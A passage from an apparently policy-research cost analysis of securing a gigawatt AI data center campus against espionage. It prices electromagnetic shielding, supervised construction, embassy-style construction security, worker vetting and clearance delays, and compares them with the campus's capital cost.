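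**Shielding.** Metal has to cover the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, so its cost grows roughly in line with floor area. The small room needs about 2.6 square feet of shielding per square foot of floor, and the hall needs about 2.2. The office baseline is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of shielding the hall. The model's $1.3 billion works out to about $150 per square foot of shielding, which is probably enough for welded steel and more than foil would require.

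The cost of supervising construction depends on how many hours of work observers have to watch. Much of the work in a data hall is installing electrical and cooling equipment, so the office baseline might be too low. The 2026 pricing guide assumes that labor accounts for 35 percent of military construction costs. At that share, labor would account for $4.2 billion of the campus's $12 billion. If an observation level of 25 percent means one hour of watching for every four hours of work, and observers earn the same as the workers, supervision would cost $1.05 billion. At 9 percent, it would cost $380 million.

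The Corps' model gives $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion for security administration, so its estimate is higher even with an office baseline. One reason may be that even a small SCIF needs a security manager, a written plan and guarded storage for materials, which make up a larger share of the total cost for a 7,500-square-foot room than for a campus. The model's factors support this explanation, since raising the observation level from 9 to 25 percent less than doubles the risk factor.

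The labor estimate could be too low or too high. Cleared observers may earn twice as much as the people they watch, which would bring the cost at 25 percent to $2.1 billion. However, data centers contain a lot of expensive factory-built equipment, so labor's share is probably below 35 percent. Some work, such as digging trenches in the parking lot, also doesn't need observers.

### Getting power and cooling through the shield

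A metal box blocks radio signals only if every opening in it does too. In an ordinary SCIF, the openings are a door, some ducts and a few cables. Each hall on the reference campus needs openings that let in 125 megawatts of electricity for its servers and let out nearly as much heat.

Power lines pass through filters that let the supply current in and stop higher-frequency signals from getting out. The number of filters depends on the current, which for a three-phase supply is:

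I = P / (√3 × V)

At 480 volts, a 125-megawatt hall draws about 150,000 amperes per phase. If each set of filters can carry 1,000 amperes, a hall needs 150 sets and the campus needs 1,200. At an assumed $100,000 per set, the campus's filters would cost $120 million. At 34,500 volts the current is only about 2,100 amperes, so an owner could use far fewer filters by placing the transformers inside the shield. Those filters would be highly specialized, though, and the shielded area would have to be larger.

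Filters remove fast signals but leave slower changes in power use, which may also reveal something about the work. The SL5 draft's dedicated power conditioning is meant to hide these slower changes. Some operators already install batteries or capacitors because the swings from large training runs can disturb the grid, so part of the cost of power conditioning may already be in the $12 billion.

Cooling openings rely on a useful property of metal tubes: air and water can flow through a narrow tube that radio waves cannot enter. For a round, air-filled tube, the lowest frequency that gets through is about 176 divided by the diameter in millimeters, in gigahertz. A quarter-inch tube therefore blocks everything below about 28 gigahertz. Well below that limit, the reduction in signal strength is approximately:

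Reduction in decibels = 32 × length / diameter

A tube four times as long as it is wide weakens the signal by more than 100 decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts its power by a factor of ten. Honeycomb panels consist of thousands of such tubes side by side.

Removing heat with water requires much smaller openings than removing it with air. If air warms by 12°C as it passes through the hall and moves through the panels at 5 meters per second, removing 125 megawatts would take about 18,600 square feet of honeycomb for the incoming air and the same again for the outgoing air. Water that warms by 10°C and flows at 3 meters per second would need 11 square feet of pipe in each direction. Air can still circulate inside the hall as long as water carries the heat out.

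Liquid cooling, which the newest AI servers already use, therefore makes shielding much easier. But a pipe filled with water lets through lower frequencies than one filled with air, so engineers may have to split the flow among narrow metal tubes. All the openings would cost about $150 million, including $30 million for pipes, fresh-air vents and fiber connections.

That figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Guidance for bolt-together shielded rooms covers enclosures of up to about 500 square feet, a thousandth the size of one hall. Some operators have used similar methods to shield data centers against electromagnetic pulses, but those sites draw far less power. The government has probably built larger TEMPEST enclosures, but the Department of Defense classifies the TEMPEST weaknesses and countermeasures of any identifiable location, so detailed public records may never be available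 for comparison. If the openings cost ten times as much as assumed, they would add $1.35 billion, or 3.6 percent of the campus's capital cost.

The other option is to shield the racks. MIRI's estimate of less than 1 percent of the computing cluster's cost would come to at most $260 million here, excluding labor. The SL5 draft calls for shielding around both the racks and the whole zone, so a campus that follows it closely would pay for both. If shielding the racks alone gave enough protection, an owner could drop the hall shielding and save $1.3 billion. The draft leaves open how strong the rack shielding has to be, and this may affect the cost more than any of its other open questions.

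### Estimate for the reference campus

| Item | Basis | One-off cost | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer walls | 680,000 sq ft at $100 | $70 million | 0.2% |
| Roofs | 4 million sq ft at $50 | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Hall shielding | Corps' factor of 0.70 on a $463 office | $1,300 million | 3.4% |
| Power and cooling openings | Filters, pipes and vents | $150 million | 0.4% |
| Shielded racks | 1 percent of computing equipment | $260 million | 0.7% |
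| Supervised work | 25 percent of construction labor | $1,050 million | 2.8% |
| **Total** | | **$3,030 million** | **8.0%** |

The total of $3.03 billion, in 2026 dollars, is well below the $4.3 billion to $5.0 billion that the Corps' model gives with shielding, mainly because walls and observers seem to cost less per square foot at this scale. A range of $2 billion to $5 billion would be reasonable. Epoch AI's factor for facilities converts the total to $394 million per year, or 4.6 percent of the campus's annual cost.

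The $1.05 billion for supervision is a form of construction security, so a total that also includes construction security based on embassy projects would count it twice. Leaving it out would reduce the building estimate to $1.98 billion, or 5.2 percent of capital cost.

### Shrinking the secure area

The surest way to reduce the cost is to secure less floor area. The 4 million square feet include electrical rooms, cooling equipment, corridors and offices. If each of the 7,000 racks needs 100 square feet, counting aisles and network equipment, the server rooms take up only 700,000 square feet. Military designers of shielded buildings likewise keep the shielded volume as small as they can.

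| Area built to the standard | One-off cost | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| All eight halls | $3.0 billion | 8.0% |
| Server rooms in all eight halls | $1.1 billion | 2.8% |
| One complete hall | $0.4 billion | 1.0% |

The middle row assumes that a third of the construction labor takes place inside the server rooms. The cost of racks, filters and pipes stays the same because the servers need the same power and cooling. Securing 18 percent of the floor therefore costs 35 percent as much as securing all of it.

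Dividing the floor into many small secure rooms would reduce the savings. The Department of Defense advises planners to merge neighboring SCIFs because one large area needs fewer alarms, less infrastructure and less accreditation work. The best layout is probably a single server room in each hall, with the transformers, pumps and chillers outside it.

That layout leaves the power and cooling equipment behind ordinary walls, so it suits an owner who mainly fears theft. Technicians could service that equipment without an escort, which would make the campus cheaper to run but let more people get close to the shield. An owner worried about both theft and sabotage could put stronger walls around the equipment rooms without metal shielding. Walls and roofs for all eight halls account for only $270 million of the estimate, so stronger walls would cost much less than extending the shielding.

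## Pricing construction under hostile surveillance from the embassy record

Watching the builders and guarding the materials would cost the reference campus about $1 billion in the United States, or 2.8 percent of its capital cost, and about $2.4 billion in the Gulf. The American figure isn't an extra cost, because the building estimate already includes this supervision. Embassies are a good check on the American figure because the State Department has spent decades building them within reach of foreign intelligence services. But data halls hold far more machines and far fewer people than embassies, so the result depends heavily on the unit used for scaling, ranging from under 1 percent to about 16 percent of the campus's capital cost.

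### Why embassies are the extreme case

The host government controls the land around an embassy, the utilities, the customs offices and often the labor supply. Its intelligence service can rent the building next door, place agents among the local workers and tamper with materials at a nearby factory. Foreign spies may also target an American campus, but they have to work covertly in a country whose police are looking for them.

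Embassies must also withstand bombings and mob attacks. A 1999 law requires all US government staff at a post to work on one site, in buildings at least 100 feet from the site's perimeter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Diplomatic Security, Embassy Construction, and the Role of Congress* (2024). The secretary of state can waive both rules, and Congress loosened them in 2022 in response to complaints of "skyrocketing costs".

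In a city, the setback uses up expensive land. The State Department's former standard design called for a 10-acre lot. If that lot is square, a 100-foot setback on every side takes up just over half of it. The same setback would take up 6 percent of the reference campus, and land there is cheap.

The department tests whether doors and windows can hold off attackers using hand tools for 5, 15 or 60 minutes. The SL5 draft allows guards 5 minutes to respond, and a 15-minute door would hold for three times that long.

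Construction security covers the period before any of these defenses work. During that period, only Americans with security clearances build the sensitive areas. The State Department's security manual (1994) describes how trained officers attach tamper-detection devices to shipping containers for building materials. A shipment counts as compromised if anyone loses control of it or the devices show signs of tampering.

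### What the embassy program has cost

The State Department began replacing its most vulnerable embassies after terrorists bombed two in East Africa in 1998. GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2018) counted 77 new embassies and consulates by the end of fiscal 2017, at a total cost of about $24 billion, or roughly $310 million each. That average is too high because the $24 billion also paid for 28 annexes and converted buildings and for work on 21 unfinished embassies.

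By fiscal 2024, the program had built 99 embassies for about $40 billion, according to GAO's *Embassy Management* (2024). That total is close to the cost of one gigawatt AI campus. Several embassies cost about $1 billion each, including those in Kabul, Mexico City and Beirut.

| Year | What the figure covers | Total | Facilities | Cost per facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Planned program | $21 billion | 201 | $104 million |
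| 2017 | Spending to date | $24 billion | 77 | $310 million |
| 2020 | Embassies still to be replaced | $58 billion | 160 | $363 million |
| 2024 | Spending to date | $40 billion | 99 | $404 million |

The first row comes from an earlier GAO review. American construction prices rose by roughly half between 2006 and 2020, so inflation explains only part of the increase from $104 million to $363 million. The two plans also cover different sets of buildings.

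In 2005, the State Department planned to finish 150 embassies by 2018, or about 10 per year, but it completed only five per year. GAO attributes the shortfall partly to funding that was adjusted for inflation only once, and partly to unplanned needs such as staff housing, quarters for Marine guards, taller walls and guard towers. In 2020, the department estimated that replacing the remaining embassies would take 25 to 30 years.

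Individual projects went better than the program as a whole. Completed embassies took about 36 months on average, and most cost increases stayed within the allowances in their budgets. But the government's costs may understate the true costs, because contractors told GAO in an earlier review that they had lost money on 42 percent of their embassy contracts.

For fiscal 2026, Congress provided $2.01 billion for the account that builds and maintains embassies, and the administration has requested $1.97 billion for 2027. About half of the request is for shared construction and maintenance programs. Consular fees and contributions from other agencies would bring those programs' funding to $2.22 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). That total would pay for 6 percent of the reference campus.

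The State Department also has more than $8 billion in its construction pipeline from earlier years. Its *FY2027 Department of State Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes plans to redirect up to $1 billion of existing funds, including more than $629 million once meant for a single new embassy in the Central African Republic.

### Cost per desk

In embassy budgets, a desk is a workspace for someone who does diplomatic work, so guards and gardeners don't count. In 2016, the State Department planned to spend $225 million on a 131-desk embassy in N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, or $1.7 million per desk. The figures below come from *Over-Budget Overseas* (2016), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

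| Post | Budget | Desks | Cost per desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dakar, Senegal | $203.6 million | 419 | $0.49 million |
| Tijuana, Mexico | $105.4 million | 157 | $0.67 million |
| Monterrey, Mexico | $185.0 million | 199 | $0.93 million |
| N'Djamena, Chad | $225.2 million | 131 | $1.72 million |
| Matamoros, Mexico | $191.5 million | 103 | $1.86 million |
| Mbabane, Swaziland | $161.7 million | 73 | $2.21 million |

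The largest post has almost six times as many desks as the smallest, but the most expensive post costs only about twice as much as the cheapest. Every post needs a perimeter wall, guarded entrances and its own utilities, however few diplomats work there.

The committee's staff blamed the high costs on the department's switch from a standard design to custom ones, but the head of the department's building office had testified that the new approach cost nothing extra. These figures don't show who was right, because Dakar and Tijuana had the standard design and the smaller, more expensive posts mostly didn't.

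### How much of an embassy's price is security

No public audit seems to divide an embassy's cost into security and everything else. GAO couldn't even separate unplanned additions from the rest of the program's spending. Land and design costs are easier to identify. In Mexico City, the State Department paid $120 million for a contaminated site and budgeted $56 million for design. Together, these equal 19 percent of the $943 million project budget.

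After the Moscow embassy scandal, State Department managers required cleared American workers to do more of the work on another embassy than the contractor had proposed. This added about $3.5 million, or 7.6 percent of the project's total cost of just over $46 million, according to the construction magazine ENR. Engineers also spent an extra $1.7 million on stone cladding instead of stucco, partly because only a cleared American team could have patched the stucco.

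Security made up the highest share of estimated construction costs in Moscow, which the State Department considered one of the most hostile places in the world for technical spying. In 1990, the department wanted $270 million to demolish its unfinished office building there and build a new one. Security-related items made up more than half of that estimate, according to GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990).

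The 7.6 percent covers only the addition of more cleared labor to a project that already had some, while the Moscow share covers every special security requirement in one of the hardest locations. Assuming half is therefore cautious for an average embassy, and probably too high for posts in friendly countries.

### The Moscow chancery

Under a 1972 agreement, a Soviet contractor supplied the materials for the new chancery, or main office building, of the American embassy in Moscow and built the chancery's foundation and frame. Construction began in 1979. According to Representative Henry Hyde's *Embassy Moscow* (1990), the first warning of Soviet bugging came in 1980 and confirmation followed in 1982 and 1983. The United States didn't lock the Soviet workers out until August 1985.

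Inspectors found eavesdropping devices throughout the building, which was about 65 percent complete. Some were embedded in the structure, and engineers worried that removing more of them would weaken the building.

The State Department originally expected the whole Moscow complex, including housing, to cost $75 million to $100 million. By 1987 Congress had appropriated $192 million, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987), which lists security upgrades, poor Soviet materials and slow Soviet work among the causes of the increase. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) reports 80 changes to the American firms' contracts, but these added only $10.9 million, so most of the overrun came from elsewhere.

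Hyde listed four options for the chancery, with a warning that the estimates were unreliable:

| Option | Estimated cost in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million |
| Replace all eight floors | $270 million |
| Finish the building and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million |

Each additional floor costs only $12 million to $15 million. Extrapolating to zero floors leaves about $160 million, which suggests that secure construction has high fixed costs, such as planning, cleared management and a protected supply line. A large campus would spread those costs over far more floor area than an embassy can.

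In December 1991, the head of the KGB gave the Americans the plans for the bugs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*. The United States still went ahead with a partial rebuild, for which Congress provided $240 million, roughly $700 million in 2026 prices. American firms with security clearances cut the building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse with American materials. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy* says the building was approved for occupancy in May 2000, almost 15 years after work stopped.

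The cost of a similar discovery at a campus gives a rough idea of what prevention is worth. Rebuilding everything except the computing equipment would cost $12 billion. Supervision costing $1.05 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that rebuild by about 9 percentage points, or 18 points if only half of the construction had to be replaced. Both thresholds are too high because they leave out the value of a stolen model and the cost of idle chips.

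### The Ashgabat embassy

The embassy in Ashgabat, Turkmenistan, had a similar overrun without any known spying. Construction began in 2015 and was due to finish in 2018 at a cost of $196.5 million. In 2022, the office of Representative Stephen Lynch forecast that the project would finish in 2026, eight years late, and cost at least $327.5 million, which is $131 million, or 67 percent, more than the original price.

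Most of the overrun came from a local planning rule. Buildings in Ashgabat must stand behind a "red line" set back from the road, and the new office building crossed it. The Turkmen government halted work in July 2016, after the department had spent $26 million on the building. American officials tried for several years to negotiate an exception, then decided to demolish the unfinished building and start again. ENR reports that the contract change for rebuilding was $114.8 million, or 88 percent of the overrun.

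The department's inspector general blamed department project managers for skipping procedures that would have revealed the rule, and the contractor for starting work without checking that it had the local permits.

The program's costs include the $131 million, none of which paid for protection. Averages based on those costs therefore combine spending on security with spending on ordinary mistakes, which take longer to fix when a foreign government controls the permits.

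### The Army's factors for building abroad

The overseas example in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' SCIF model uses the same room size and office price as the American one, but places the SCIF in a friendly country with cleared staff nearby. The construction factor rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and the security labor factor from 0.90 to 2.10. The added cost rises from $3.2 million to $5.9 million, mostly because of security labor.

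The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers charges more for unfriendly countries, where materials are harder to ship and buy, and for places where security staff have to fly in. For large halls with TEMPEST shielding and the highest threat rating, the factors are:

| Location | Construction | Security labor | Total | Cost for 4 million sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2.70 | $5.0 billion |
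| Friendly country, cleared staff nearby | 1.60 | 2.50 | 4.10 | $7.6 billion |
| Friendly country, staff flown in | 1.60 | 3.00 | 4.60 | $8.5 billion |
| Unfriendly country, staff flown in | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.10 | $9.4 billion |

The last column uses the office price of $463 per square foot. The overseas results range from 20 to 25 percent of the campus's capital cost, enough to count as major. Like the American result, they are probably too high, because the model seems to overstate security labor at this scale.

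The ratios between the rows are more useful than the totals. Security labor costs about 1.9 times as much in a friendly country as in the United States if cleared staff live nearby, 2.3 times as much if they have to fly in, and 2.5 times as much in an unfriendly country.

### Scaling an embassy up to a campus

Embassy costs can be scaled to the campus by site, desk or floor area. All prices below are in 2026 dollars, adjusted with the Turner index.

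The price per site is the department's 2020 estimate of $363 million for each remaining embassy, or about $460 million today. For the campus's 500 permanent staff, the price per desk is N'Djamena's $1.7 million, or about $2.6 million today. The London embassy, used here as an example for floor area, had a budget of $1.023 billion for roughly 500,000 square feet, which is about $2,000 per square foot, or $3,000 in 2026 prices.

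| Unit | Embassy price | Quantity at the campus | Whole cost | Half of it, as security | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | $460 million | 1 | $0.46 billion | $0.23 billion | 0.6% |
| Desk | $2.6 million | 500 | $1.3 billion | $0.65 billion | 1.7% |
| Square foot | $3,000 | 4 million | $12 billion | $6 billion | 15.8% |

The highest result is 26 times the lowest, which is too wide a range to show whether the cost is marginal or major.

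Cost per desk is the worst of these measures for a data center. An embassy needs more secure floor area when it has more diplomats, but the floor area of a campus depends on its machines. If better automation cut the staff from 500 to 250, the estimated cost of protection would fall by half, although the walls and the number of servers would be the same. Counting the 487 officers of the heavy guard force along with the original 500 staff would nearly double the original estimate.

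Pricing by site gives a 1,000-acre campus the same cost as a 10-acre embassy. Pricing by floor area at least accounts for the size of the job, but it multiplies fixed costs that would be incurred only once on a large campus. The price per square foot also includes things a server hall doesn't need, such as consular waiting rooms and the London embassy's custom glass facade.

A percentage of construction cost is a better basis, because construction security mostly means supervising work and materials. Extra cleared labor was 7.6 percent of the cost of the embassy that ENR described. Applied to the campus's $12 billion of construction, land and utility works, that percentage gives $910 million, close to the $1.05 billion estimated from observer hours. One old project is weak evidence, and the match may be partly luck. The Moscow embassy's share would give more than $6 billion, but that building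 stood in the adversary's capital and had to be secured against bugs already in its frame.

### What carries over to an American campus

The Soviet Union took more care with its own embassy in Washington. *The Secrets of Mount Alto* (Kessler, 1987) describes how eight Soviet observers watched the construction and nothing moved on the site without their approval. After finding a bug in a toilet partition, they inspected all materials on arrival and took apart window and door frames. They allowed precast concrete only if workers cast it on site under Soviet observation, because someone could hide devices in the mix. X-raying all the structural steel cost an extra $50,000, perhaps $200,000 in today's money.

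Inspection on this model is cheap compared with the campus budget. Even 100 times the Soviet X-ray bill would be only $20 million, or 0.05 percent of the campus's capital cost. But watching deliveries would not reveal threats such as the tunnel that the FBI dug under the Soviet embassy, according to press reports in 2001.

The number of observers is harder to compare. At an assumed $200,000 per observer per year, $1.05 billion would pay for 2,100 observers for a construction period of two and a half years. The campus is much larger than an embassy, but 2,100 is still very large compared with eight. An owner who concentrated on the server rooms and the materials that go into them could probably manage with far fewer.

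The Soviet rule against precast concrete would be hard to follow at a data center. Builders save time by ordering transformers, cooling units and whole electrical rooms from factories, often abroad, and installing them as finished blocks. Opening each block on site to inspect it would lose much of that time. It would be more practical to place inspectors in the factories and ship the blocks in sealed, monitored containers, and the State Department already has procedures for that kind of shipment.

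An American owner can avoid many of the other embassy costs. The campus has enough land for any setback, American suppliers and workers are nearby, and no foreign government can halt the project over a permit. An owner in Texas could still repeat the Ashgabat mistake, because local governments can halt a project over permits too.

Site teams may break security rules even on well-funded projects. The US embassy in London is in an allied capital and is one of the most expensive the State Department has ever built. The team there let foreign workers without clearances onto the site before full screening, broke the rules for buying materials for classified areas, and left communications cables unsecured, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The committee's staff thought managers probably cut corners because of pressure to move in on time. An AI company in a hurry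 to turn on its chips would be under the same pressure.

### What changes in the Gulf

A campus in the Gulf is closer to the embassy case. The host governments are friendly to the United States, but they have their own intelligence services and an interest in advanced AI. Many of the construction workers are migrants from countries where an American vetting team would struggle to check backgrounds. Most of the cleared observers would have to fly in.

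Multiplying the American supervision estimate by the Corps' ratio of 2.3 gives $2.4 billion. The higher construction factor adds $370 million for shipping and buying materials. Together, these changes raise the estimate for building all eight halls to the classified-room standard from $3.0 billion to $4.8 billion, or 12.6 percent of capital cost. With the Corps' factors for an unfriendly country, the estimate would be $5.5 billion, or about 14 percent.

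Securing only the server rooms would cost about $1.6 billion in the Gulf, compared with $1.1 billion in the United States. The Gulf figure is 4.3 percent of capital cost, just below the 5 percent threshold, but this option would leave the power and cooling equipment with less protection in a region where Iran has already attacked data centers. The State Department's buildings in the region face the same threat, and part of the $1 billion it plans to redirect is for construction needs created by Iranian attacks on its overseas facilities.

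## Pricing vetted workers and lost time

Background investigations for the reference campus's permanent staff and guards would cost about $6 million, a negligible one-time expense in a $38 billion budget. Investigating every construction worker as well would add $56 million to $112 million, at most 0.3 percent of capital cost. Vetting and inspections can cost far more if they delay the campus's opening. Each month of delay costs the owner of a gigawatt campus roughly $450 million, about as much as three years of the heavy guard force.

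### What it costs to investigate a worker

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations and bills other agencies for them. Under the price list that took effect in October 2026 (DCSA, 2025), a Tier 5 investigation, which a Top Secret clearance requires, costs $5,890. The Defense Department pays $6,240, which includes adjudication, the decision on whether to grant the clearance. The equivalent price for a Secret clearance is $735.

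Interviews probably account for most of the difference. When an agency orders them separately, DCSA charges $1,139 for a detailed interview with the applicant and $424 for each conversation with someone who knows the applicant. One applicant interview and ten of these conversations would cost $5,379.

A private company cannot order an investigation from this list. Its workers can get clearances only if a government agency sponsors them, usually for a classified contract. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore replaces clearances with private vetting at five levels. The highest level includes interviews with the worker and with references, which a private investigator could probably provide at a similar price, so the federal fee is a reasonable guide to what private vetting would cost. But a private investigator can't search the government's intelligence files, and the draft leaves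 open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5.

The table uses the $6,240 price.

| Group | People | One-off fees | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 500 | $3.1 million | 0.01% |
| Permanent staff and heavy guard force | 987 | $6.2 million | 0.02% |
| Construction workers at the peak | 9,000 | $56 million | 0.15% |
| Construction workers, allowing for turnover | 18,000 | $112 million | 0.30% |

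Vetting also has a yearly cost. NNSA's 2027 request for personnel security is $83.0 million for more than 60,000 people, or about $1,400 per person. At that rate, vetting the 987 staff and guards would cost $1.4 million per year. The Department of Energy includes the Human Reliability Program in this budget line, but most NNSA workers are not in the program, so a campus that held everyone to the program's standard would pay more. Even at $10,000 per person, vetting would cost $10 million per year, or 0.1 percent of the campus's annual cost.

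Automated monitoring is the cheapest part. DCSA charges at most $95 per person per year to continuously check the criminal, financial and other records of people in national security jobs.

### How many people build a gigawatt campus

Abilene, the closest match to the reference campus, has had up to 9,000 workers on site and used nearly 20 million hours of labor, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026). Souders is an executive at Oracle, which runs the data center. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* puts the workforce at about 6,000 but notes that the number fluctuates. Meta (2026) expects more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak for a new 1-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana.

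The estimate uses the highest of these figures, 9,000. More people than that would need investigating, because crews leave when they finish their part of the work and others replace them. The 18,000 in the table is based on the assumption of two people for every job at the peak.

The estimated cost of vetting staff is probably too high, because it is based on 500 permanent jobs at the reference campus and only about 300 are expected at each of the Abilene and Lebanon sites.

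The Abilene hours also provide a check on the building estimate's $1.05 billion for supervised work. One hour of watching for every four hours of work would take 5 million observer hours, so $1.05 billion works out to $210 per observer hour. At $200,000 a year, the figure assumed in the embassy comparison, an observer costs about $100 per hour, for a total of $500 million. The $1.05 billion therefore looks high, although the Abilene hours exclude factory inspections and Oracle published them before the site was finished.

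### Why the fee understates the price

The *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), from a job board for cleared workers, puts the number of people with clearances at 3.7 million in late 2023, including about 1.26 million at Top Secret level. An owner looking for cleared builders can't tell from these figures how many are electricians or pipefitters, and the government doesn't seem to publish a count by trade.

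A rough calculation suggests that few electricians have Top Secret clearances. About 0.7 percent of the 170 million people in the American labor force have them. At the same rate, about 6,000 of the country's roughly 800,000 electricians would have them. The real number is probably lower, because many clearances belong to soldiers, analysts and engineers. The contractor Rosendin alone had about 1,800 craft workers at Abilene at its peak, according to Construction Digest. A second or third campus would soon exhaust the supply, and most cleared electricians already work on government projects.

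These workers are hard to find even without a clearance requirement. ThinkSet Magazine (2026), published by a consultancy, describes a severe shortage of electricians, plumbers and heating and cooling technicians for American data centers. Requiring Top Secret clearances would also exclude everyone who isn't a US citizen. Roughly a quarter of construction workers in the US were born abroad, and many of them have not been naturalized.

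The owner can respond in three ways: pay more, escort uncleared workers, or wait for new clearances.

**Higher wages.** The *Security Clearance Guide 2026* cites a pay premium of $30,000 to $45,000 a year for mid-career workers with access to the most sensitive intelligence. Twenty million hours is about 10,000 years of full-time work, so the same premium would raise the construction budget by $300 million to $450 million, which is 0.8 to 1.2 percent of capital cost and several times the investigation fees. The premium is based mostly on office and technical jobs, so it may be wrong for the building trades, and it could rise sharply if several campuses recruited at once.

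**Escorts.** Adamo Security's *Five tips for creating an effective and clear CSP*, advice from a company that builds secure rooms, warns that providing one cleared escort for every five workers could cost millions on a 100,000-square-foot building with 200 to 300 workers. At Abilene's peak, the same ratio would require 1,800 escorts. The project's 20 million hours of work would need 4 million escort hours, which would cost $400 million at $100 per hour. The building estimate already includes this supervision, priced another way, so the $400 million isn't an additional cost.

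Cleared workers would need less supervision. At these prices, paying the premium for them would cost less than the estimated $1.05 billion for supervision, but only if enough cleared workers existed. A realistic plan would probably use cleared crews in the server rooms and supervise uncleared crews elsewhere.

Ordinary SCIF rules require less than either option. *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, recommends American companies and citizens but also allows permanent residents. *ICS 705-1*, the intelligence standard for these facilities, requires trained construction observers only for projects outside the United States whose builders lack clearances. An American owner who supervises every worker therefore exceeds the standard. The threat of a state operation could justify the extra caution, at least in the rooms that will hold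 the model weights.

Permanent staff bring similar costs every year. The $30,000 to $45,000 premium for 500 people adds $15 million to $23 million. The guards' price already reflects cleared workers' pay. Keeping two extra people in each of the eight halls around the clock, to meet the SL5 draft's two-person and escort rules, would take 78 employees and cost $12 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. With the personnel security costs above, the total is roughly $28 million to $45 million a year, or 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the campus's annual cost.

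### How long a clearance takes

A contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

An earlier article, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), gives 227 days for Top Secret, but that figure leaves out the slowest 10 percent of cases, so the increase to 243 days may reflect only the change in method. The officials responsible for federal vetting track their reforms in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). It gives a lower government-wide average for high-risk positions, 148 days for the fastest 90 percent of cases, against a target of 75 days.

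Many people start work before their full investigation is finished. An agency can let them begin after a preliminary determination, which relies on quick checks of forms, fingerprints and key databases. These determinations took 24 days on average for high-risk positions. About 80 percent of workers can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. A campus could use the same approach for staff who work outside the Red Zone, but using it for people with access to the weights would defeat much of the purpose of vetting.

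Waiting times for clearances could get longer. DCSA's pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Applications for 9,000 builders at one campus would add about 6 percent to that backlog, and applications for ten such campuses would add nearly 60 percent.

DCSA also hopes to speed up its work with AI. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official describes using AI to make very small decisions and then pass them to a person. Even if investigations were instant, contractors would still wait 146 days for paperwork and adjudication unless those stages became faster too.

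The SL5 Task Force plans to let AI companies activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. At current speeds, a company that began Top Secret-style vetting on the day of that decision would miss the target by about two months, so it would have to vet people in advance.

### What a month of delay costs

The best public estimate of the cost of delay comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The report models a 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States that a hyperscaler pays for with its own cash. Opening a year late would reduce the project's value by $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of roughly $10 billion.

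That $10 billion is the project's life-cycle value, meaning all its future income minus its costs, with later years discounted. The main assumptions are:

- Each Nvidia GB200 chip initially earns $10 per hour, and this price falls as newer chips appear.
- Customers or the owner use the chips 70 percent of the time.
- The owner replaces the chips every four years and runs the site for 12 years.
- The site is then worth eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation.
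- Future money loses 6 percent of its value per year, after inflation.
- Half of the weight goes to a site that waits for a grid connection, and half to one that starts on its own gas power.

The discount rate explains most of the result. If a delay of t years pushes every payment back by the same amount, a project worth V loses approximately:

Loss = V × (1 − 1 / 1.06^t)

For a one-year delay, this is 5.7 percent of V, close to the model's 5.5 percent. The owner loses much less than a year's revenue because most of the income arrives later instead of disappearing, and much of the spending is postponed too.

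Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the analysis is similar for a 1-gigawatt site, because servers and most construction costs grow with computing capacity. Multiplying their results by ten gives the following losses in 2025 dollars:

| Delay | 100 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | Per month at 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt, using the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion | $593 million | $1.4 billion |
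| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion | $588 million | $2.9 billion |
| 1 year | $543 million | $5.4 billion | $453 million | $5.7 billion |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.8 billion | $487 million | $8.4 billion |

The monthly cost varies because the model discounts money one year at a time. An extra month of delay can push billions of dollars of chip purchases into the next year, which makes it look cheaper. The one-year result gives the lowest monthly cost, so $450 million is conservative. Rounding the yearly loss down to $500 million per 100 megawatts would give about $420 million a month.

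As a rough check, Epoch AI's capital recovery factor of 0.24 puts the cost of the campus's $26 billion of computing equipment at $6.2 billion per year, or $520 million per month. An owner whose chips have arrived but can't run pays that much without getting any use from them. This measures the same loss in a different way, so it shouldn't be added to the earlier figure.

The true cost could be higher or lower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider their revenue estimates much less certain than their cost estimates, and the value of the site after 12 years strongly affects the total. The model also leaves out what an AI developer might lose if a competitor trained a better model first, but a security delay costs little if the campus is still waiting for power.

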